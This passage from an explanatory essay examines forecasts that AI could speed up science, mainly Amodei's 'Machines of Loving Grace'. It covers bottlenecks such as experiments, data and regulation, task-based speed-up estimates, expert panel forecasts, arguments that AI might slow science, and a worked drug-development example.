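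The A-Lab's revised claims about new materials show what can go wrong when only one bottleneck is removed. In November 2023, its scientists at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported that robots had made 41 of 58 computer-predicted new inorganic materials in 17 days. Robert Palgrave of University College London, Leslie Schoop of Princeton and their colleagues re-examined the data and concluded that none of the materials was new. In about two-thirds of cases, they thought, the laboratory had probably made a known material in which different atoms share the same positions at random, and the software had mistaken it for a new, ordered one. The correction took 26 months. Robots had removed the bottleneck in making samples, but reliable identification was still in short supply, and the extra samples made the shortage worse.

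People still do most laboratory work, and advice can't fully replace their practical skill. In a 2026 randomised trial with 153 novices, 5.2% of those using mid-2025 AI models completed the main series of virology-related laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6% of those using only the internet. Robots remove the need for this skill in routine procedures. Griffin and colleagues expect automation to be harder for work that involves complicated handling, human participants or slow processes such as the progress of a disease.

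New facilities also take money and time. The University of Toronto's programme of self-driving laboratories received a seven-year grant of about 200 million Canadian dollars in 2023. A new laboratory building commonly takes several years to plan, build and equip, though a company can put robots into an existing one sooner. After that, the growth rate matters most. Laboratory capacity that grows by 3% a year takes 78 years to increase tenfold, compared with about nine years at 30% a year and a little over three years if it doubles annually. AI could speed up this growth by designing cheaper robots and by making each experiment valuable enough to attract investment, but factories would still have to build the robots.

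### Which limits give way first

Amodei says the key question about getting around limits is "how fast it all happens and in what order." The table below gives a rough order, with times measured from the day when AI at the level he describes is available and somebody is willing to pay to use it. A limit "yields" when it holds research back much less than it does now.

One objection to any such list is that it underrates what so much thinking could find. *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a LessWrong forum discussion of Amodei's essay, includes a comment that, given many times more intellectual work than civilisation has ever spent on any subject, nobody can be confident there is no way round most of his bottlenecks. This is a good reason to call limits permanent only when they come from physics, mathematics or lost information. It is a weaker reason to expect quick results, since people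 have to find a way round, build it and check that it works.

The placements under "decades" are the most doubtful. The fusion reactor ITER has been under construction since 2013 and won't begin plasma experiments until the mid-2030s at the earliest, according to Griffin and colleagues, but other groups hope to get results sooner with smaller machines. A design that makes the giant instrument unnecessary would move that row up to "years". A virtual cell could also arrive much earlier than the table suggests if a cheap, uniform test supplies the right data.

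| Yields within | Limit | Reason | Basis for the placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | Searching existing records | AI agents can read public databases without new measurements | Recent cases, some of them disputed |
| Months | Planning and analysing experiments | The work runs on computers that already exist | Judgement |
| Years | Number of routine experiments | Robots can do many of them, but companies must build and test the facilities | Judgement, from present projects |
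| Years | Training data, where one cheap test suits many samples | Laboratories have already made hundreds of thousands of measurements with a single method | Protein stability and RNA projects |
| Years | Cost of a measurement | A new sequencing method took nine years to reach the market, then cut costs about 900-fold in four | One case; that AI would shorten the nine years is judgement |
| Years | Waits for grants, contracts and approvals | Some institutions already act in days or weeks, but the others must agree to change | Judgement |
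| Decades | Most experiments on living cells | A virtual cell must predict responses far outside its data, and biologists must learn when to trust it | Judgement, very uncertain |
| Decades | Giant instruments, such as colliders | Governments must pay for them, and crews must build them | Past and planned projects |
| Decades | Evidence of effects that take a lifetime to appear | Researchers can trust an early marker only after comparing it with later outcomes | Judgement |
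| Never | The speed of light and the minimum energy for a task | No design can break a physical law | Established physics |
| Never | Forecasting a particular day's weather a year ahead | If errors double every two days, it needs about 10⁵⁵ times more precise starting measurements | Mathematics, with an approximate doubling time |
| Never | Records that no longer exist in any form | Theories about them can improve, but nobody can measure what has gone | Logic; whether a given record is truly lost is judgement |

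## How much faster science could go: estimates and disagreements

The best-known estimate of how much AI could speed up science is Amodei's forecast of 50 to 100 years of biological progress in the first 5 to 10 years after powerful AI arrives. Pairing the low ends of the two ranges, or the high ends, gives a tenfold speed-up. The other pairings give fivefold (50 years of progress in 10) and twentyfold (100 in 5).

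Amodei expects this progress to include reliable prevention or treatment of nearly all natural infectious diseases, prevention of Alzheimer's, and cures for most mental illness. He admits that he used no rigorous method to draw up the list, and at least one item, his forecast for cancer, goes beyond a century of progress. He notes that cancer death rates have fallen by about 2% a year for decades. Another 100 years at that rate would cut them by 87%. He thinks a cut of 95% or more is possible, and reaching 95% at that rate would take about 148 years.

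Amodei's forecast assumes that AI does nearly everything biologists do, including directing experiments and inventing new methods. He says the most common misconception about his view is that AI would only be a tool for analysing data. People who picture AI this way expect much less from it, since analysis can't repair bad data.

### Four premises

Amodei begins his case by claiming that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of biology's progress. Most of his examples are tools for measuring or changing living things. They include better microscopes, genome sequencing, CRISPR, optogenetics (which makes neurons fire when light shines on them) and CAR-T therapy, which reprogrammes a patient's immune cells to attack cancer. He quotes the biologist Sydney Brenner, who ranked new techniques ahead of new discoveries and new ideas as sources of progress.

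The examples are persuasive, but "more than half" is an impression, and it still leaves much of the progress to other work. If AI made the major discoveries ten times faster and the other half of progress continued as before, biology would advance 5.5 times as fast (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1). Amodei says that everything else mostly follows from the tools, but so far it has followed slowly. Researchers built the first CAR-type receptors in the late 1980s, and the first CAR-T therapy didn't reach the American market until 2017.

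His second premise is that these discoveries come from skill, since the same few people often make several of them. If 100 major discoveries fell at random among 100,000 biologists, a rough calculation gives only about 0.05 expected repeats, because there are 4,950 pairs of discoveries and each pair has a 1 in 100,000 chance of sharing a discoverer. A handful of repeat discoverers is enough to rule out pure chance, but not to distinguish the effect of their skill from that of the money that follows success. *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem* (Channing and Ghosh, 2025) adds that stories of lone genius leave out the assistants and technicians whose work made the discovery possible.

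Amodei also observes that successful projects often began as cheap afterthoughts, which suggests that ingenuity mattered more than resources. But nobody keeps a list of the ones that failed. If there were thousands, trying many ideas may have mattered as much as having good ones.

The third premise is that many discoveries could have come years earlier. The history of CRISPR supports this only in part, because biologists spent many of those years waiting for data. Amodei's other example is the messenger RNA behind the COVID-19 vaccines. Katalin Karikó, one of its pioneers, struggled for years to get grants, and her university demoted her in 1995. She already had the idea, and the work could have gone faster with more support for it. A million AI geniuses would face the same problem unless they could persuade funders or had laboratories of their own. Some tools also arrived with little delay.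 In 2002 and 2003, biologists described the light-sensitive algal proteins used in optogenetics, and by 2005 neuroscientists were using one to control neurons.

The last premise is that many of the discoveries, perhaps most, don't depend on one another, so researchers can pursue them in parallel. But several items on Amodei's list depended on others on it. Mojica needed genome sequences to work out what CRISPR was for. COVID-19 vaccine designers used the virus's genome, and earlier work with electron microscopes had helped researchers learn how to hold the viral protein in the right shape.

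AlphaFold depended on decades of measurements. Duraisamy, in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, guesses that producing its training data took 100,000 years of PhD-level work. Channing and Ghosh also credit CASP, a recurring blind test of structure prediction that gave the field a common problem and a way to score answers. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that the clearest AI breakthroughs cluster in fields that already have strong data infrastructure. Amodei may be right that hundreds of discoveries are within reach today, but a century's worth would include many that need tools nobody has built yet.

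### The complaint that he is too cautious

Some critics think Amodei's forecast is too low because it assumes that AI stops near the level of the best humans. *Dario probably doesn't believe in superintelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a vastly smarter mind could overcome limits that seem fundamental to people. Its author thinks such a mind could develop advanced nanotechnology in less than a couple of decades. One commenter adds that extra intelligence probably keeps helping far beyond the human level, since people differ greatly in ability even though all human brains run on about 20 watts.

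Amodei expects AI to keep getting smarter, but thinks other limits will reduce the effect. In an interview quoted by commenters on *Dario probably doesn't believe in superintelligence*, he doubted that a "Machine God" would do much better than 100 million geniuses on problems such as those in biology. He accepts that the ceiling is extremely high in chess and Go, where a player needs nothing from the outside world.

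The LessWrong commenter who mentioned the 20 watts also argues that the known laws of physics fit on a postcard, so once those laws are established, experiments mainly save computing time. But as another commenter replies, the laws don't describe what a dog is. A mind that knew every law of physics would still have to find out which molecules are in a dog's cells and how they are arranged.

The two sides disagree about how far greater intelligence would reduce the number of experimental rounds. In the cell laboratory example, five rounds take 70 days even with instant thinking. If a genius needs only three rounds, the project takes 42 days. A far greater mind that predicts the answer and runs one experiment to confirm it needs 14 days. The critics are right that Amodei gives no reason why the number of rounds should stop falling at the human level. But they give no evidence of how much further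 it would fall, and in this example going from three rounds to one makes the project only three times faster.

Amodei's forecast also partly describes the speed he wants. He writes that it is probably close to the fastest change society can absorb without extreme turbulence, so it isn't necessarily an upper limit on how fast science could go.

### An estimate built from nine tasks

Hebenstreit and colleagues started from individual projects. They divided biomedical research into nine tasks: reading the literature, forming hypotheses, designing experiments, getting ethics approval and permits, running experiments, analysing data, interpreting results, writing the paper, and publishing it. They classed running experiments as physical work and the other eight tasks as cognitive.

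Hebenstreit and colleagues then collected 20 reported speed-ups from 16 publications. Most were either below threefold or above tenfold for physical tasks and fiftyfold for cognitive ones. They chose a factor of 2 from the lower group to represent what current AI can do in both kinds of task. They chose factors of 25 for physical tasks and 100 for cognitive tasks from the upper group to represent a future system that works with little supervision. The table shows how many months their three-year example project, which includes three months of biological waiting, would take.

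| Cognitive work | Experiments unaided | Experiments 2× faster | Experiments 25× faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 36.0 | 31.5 | 27.4 |
| 2× faster | 24.0 | 19.5 | 15.4 |
| 100× faster | 12.2 | 7.7 | 3.6 |

Speeding up both kinds of work by today's factor of 2 makes the project 1.8 times as fast. The tenfold gain in the bottom right corner requires both of the large factors, and the evidence for the cognitive one comes from narrow demonstrations. In one, a system wrote a Wikipedia-style article in 8 minutes, while human editors report taking 10 to 40 hours.

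The eight cognitive tasks also include a lot of waiting for other people. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite one study in which peer review took 17 weeks and another in which reviewers spent about six hours on each round. An AI that helps a reviewer think 100 times faster therefore saves less than six hours per round, unless the reviewer also starts sooner. If such waits make up a quarter of the 24 months spent on cognitive tasks and don't get shorter, the project takes 9.5 months instead of 3.6, and the speed-up falls from tenfold to 3.8-fold.

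The eight senior researchers who reviewed the factors had each led a published project, and these projects took six years on average. All seven who gave an opinion on experimental design thought a hundredfold speed-up was too high, and seven of the eight thought the same for forming hypotheses. Seven also rejected the factor of 25 for running experiments. They were more willing to accept large gains in paperwork. Four of seven found a hundredfold speed-up plausible for ethics approval, and four of eight found it plausible for writing the paper.

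Surprisingly, the experienced scientists in the survey expect AI to speed up committee work more than generating hypotheses. They may know how much of their creative work is hard to automate, or they may overestimate it. The survey is a useful check on the published speed-up factors but a poor basis for new ones, because it covered only eight people, all of whom saw those factors before answering.

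Hebenstreit and colleagues deliberately left out new methods, such as replacing an animal experiment with a simulation or using AI to choose fewer experiments. This makes their estimate easier to defend, but it also limits the speed-up they can find. In the tenfold case, a new method that halved the biological waiting would cut the project to 2.1 months, a 17-fold speed-up. Removing the wait entirely would cut it to 0.6 months, a 60-fold speed-up.

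Their tenfold figure matches Amodei's but doesn't confirm it, because they estimate how quickly a future AI could finish one project with today's methods, whereas he forecasts the progress of a whole field and expects most of it to come from new methods.

### How much of research is thinking?

Much of the disagreement is about the share of research time that AI could remove. Blekhman gives an example in which reading the literature and forming hypotheses take 5% of a project, so making them 100 times faster saves less than 5% of the time. Duraisamy, an engineer who studies turbulence, suggests that AI could address perhaps 30% of what slows commercial aviation and 90% of what slows pure mathematics. The ceiling in the table is the maximum overall speedup under Amdahl's law if the work AI can address becomes instant.

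| Source | Work that AI speeds up | Share of time | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blekhman | Reading and hypotheses in biomedicine | 5% | 1.05× |
| Duraisamy | Whatever AI can address in aviation | 30% | 1.4× |
| Hebenstreit and colleagues, example project | Everything except experiments | 67% | 3× |
| Hebenstreit and colleagues, eight real projects | Everything except experiments | 73% | 3.7× |
| Duraisamy | Whatever AI can address in mathematics | 90% | 10× |

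The three biomedical rows have ceilings ranging from 1.05 to 3.7, mostly because they count different tasks. Blekhman leaves out data analysis and writing, which AI clearly speeds up, while Hebenstreit and colleagues count journal delays as thinking time. A fair figure probably lies between the two, but only the figures for the eight real projects are based on researchers' estimates of their own time, which they made from memory.

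Blekhman also expects a long delay before any gain appears. He compares AI with office computers, which firms bought in large numbers in the 1980s without visibly raising productivity until the late 1990s. He also cites a survey of executives in which about 90% of firms reported that AI had made no measurable difference to their productivity over three years. Those firms aren't laboratories, and for much of that time they had far weaker AI than today's. But the computer example is a good reason to forecast when a speed-up will happen separately from how large it will be.

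### What expert panels expect

Expert surveys mostly cover when AI will reach some level of ability, and less often how much science would speed up as a result. The largest recent effort is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute set up in 2025 to collect regular forecasts from AI researchers, economists and others. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, report that the vast majority of its forecasts fall far short of what the leaders of AI companies predict. Disagreement between the experts accounts for about half of the variation in their answers, and each expert's own uncertainty accounts for the rest.

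The median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous mathematics problems with a $1 million prize each. Within a year of the report, OpenAI had claimed a solution to one of them, Navier–Stokes, and a result on another, Yang–Mills theory. Mathematicians have not yet accepted either. Anyone who expected success by 2026 would have given a much higher probability, though success that early wouldn't refute a 60% forecast for 2040.

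Amodei's 5 to 10 years start when powerful AI arrives, so his forecast depends on that date. In the spring of 2026, the panel forecast when a similar kind of AI would arrive, one that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that isn't mainly physical (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). Assuming such AI arrives before 2100, the median forecast is 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who have unusually good records of prediction. Someone who accepted both the experts' date and Amodei's speed-up would expect his century of biology to be complete between 2055 and 2060.

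The Forecasting Research Institute itself says in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* that recent test results suggest the panel's median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The panel's answers are also easy to misread. The institute revised an early report because of an error involving a question that asked panelists to predict other people's later judgement, according to a discussion of its *Introducing LEAP*.

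### Could AI slow science down?

*Could AI slow science?*, a July 2025 essay by the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that AI may harm science. Scientists published about 500 times as many papers in 2015 as in 1900, but by the available measures, progress stayed constant or slowed. For example, scientists who compared Nobel-winning discoveries from the 1910s to the 1980s rated the later ones about as important as the earlier ones. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that all such measures have flaws, and that one of them doesn't count AlphaFold as disruptive research.

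They suspect that the large number of papers is part of the problem. Suppose a field publishes 1,000 papers a year, ten of which contain an important new idea, and a researcher has time to read 200. If she chooses at random, she can expect to find two of the ideas. If AI doubles the number of papers without adding important ideas, she can expect to find only one. She would probably stick to papers by well-known authors instead, which makes it even harder for a new idea to spread. But if AI could pick out the right 200 papers for her, she would see all ten.

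AI also makes it easier to publish mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor found that even before chatbots, errors in using machine learning had affected more than 600 papers in 30 fields. They also cite a review of more than 400 papers on diagnosing COVID-19 with AI, none of which had produced a clinically useful tool.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that good predictions can keep a bad theory in use. Astronomers who put the Earth at the centre of the universe predicted the planets' positions well by adding small circles, called epicycles, to their orbits. An AI model trained on 10 million orbits likewise predicted orbits accurately without learning the law of gravity. Narayanan and Kapoor say that accuracy couldn't settle the matter in astronomy, and that the Sun-centred theory won because it was simpler. But this leaves out what Galileo saw through his telescope in 1610: Venus goes through a full set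 of phases, which the Earth-centred model did not allow. A new kind of measurement may expose a wrong theory even after accurate predictions have kept it in use for a long time.

Solving problems can even drive researchers out of a field. The mathematician William Thurston recalled that he proved so many of the main theorems about foliations, a topic in geometry, that other people stopped working on it, although interesting questions remained. AI could have the same effect on many fields at once if researchers earn credit only for solving problems.

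One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor objects that they discuss AI similar to the models of 2025, while the company leaders they criticise predict AI that is far more capable. This is a fair objection to using their essay against Amodei, because limits on human attention matter much less if AI systems read the papers and carry out the next experiment. The evidence also shows that progress per paper is falling, but not that the extra papers are reducing total progress. The essay gives good reason not to count papers as progress, but only weak reason to forecast that AI will slow science.

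### A worked forecast for one drug programme

The trade magazine Drug Target Review calls claims of tenfold faster drug development misleading, because they take a speedup in the work before human trials and apply it to the whole process. The following example, which uses illustrative figures throughout, shows how to avoid that mistake.

A drug programme takes 12 years: 3 years of thinking, 2 of experiments, 4 of following patients, and 3 of starting trials and waiting for regulators to review them. Each row of the table includes the changes from the rows above it.

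| Change | Thinking | Experiments | Follow-up | Start-up and review | Total years | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 12 | 1× |
| Thinking becomes instant | 0 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 9 | 1.3× |
| Start-up and review fall to 1 year | 0 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 7 | 1.7× |
| Follow-up halves | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 2.4× |

Instant thinking saves three years. Hospitals and regulators acting faster would save another two, and so would drugs whose effects show sooner. If a forecaster gives each of those two changes an even chance, independently of the other, the programme has a 25% chance of taking 9 years, a 50% chance of taking 7 and a 25% chance of taking 5.

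Faster AI also makes reform more valuable. Cutting two years from start-up and review makes today's 12-year programme 1.2 times as fast, but the 9-year programme almost 1.3 times as fast. To make the whole programme ten times as fast, companies would have to finish it in 1.2 years, close to the one year that Amodei thinks possible for a very effective drug.

Throughput could grow much more. Suppose companies start ten programmes a year today and 100 a year once all three changes are in place. For the first five years, only programmes already under way finish, at ten a year if they keep their old pace. After that, 100 of the new programmes also finish each year. Over the first ten years, 600 programmes finish instead of 100, though many will end in failure, as they do now.

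Running ten times as many programmes would need about ten times as many patients, unless the drugs worked well enough to be tested in smaller trials. It also wouldn't shorten the wait for a drug whose design depends on the result of an earlier programme. Two five-year programmes in a row take ten years, which is much less than 24, but still allow only two successive attempts in the decade.

### Questions to ask of any field

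1. **What would count as progress?** Papers, approved drugs and lives saved can grow at very different rates. Duraisamy says that in parts of turbulence research, even the specialists are unsure what progress would consist of.
2. **How much of the calendar do researchers spend thinking?** A laboratory's own records are better evidence than memory. They should separate the hours a reviewer works from the weeks a paper waits for her.
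3. **How long is the longest chain of experiments?** Ask a specialist which results must come before which, and how long each takes to get.
4. **What would run out first if there were ten times as many projects?** Duraisamy sorts the obstacles into insight, routine work, experiments and data, infrastructure and capital, and verification. AI directly supplies only the first two.
5. **How cheaply can somebody tell a right answer from a wrong one?** If a computer can do it in seconds, AI can try millions of answers. If it takes a four-year trial, AI has to choose well before anyone starts.
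6. **Why did past discoveries come late?** If nobody had thought of the idea, more intelligence would have helped. If somebody had thought of it and couldn't get a grant, the delay was about money and trust.
7. **Could a new method remove the slowest step?** A forecast that leaves this out is probably too low for the long run. One that includes it should allow time to invent the method and to check it against the old one.
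8. **When does the clock start?** "Ten times faster" means little without a date, and the date depends on when capable AI arrives and on when laboratories, funders and regulators are ready to use it.
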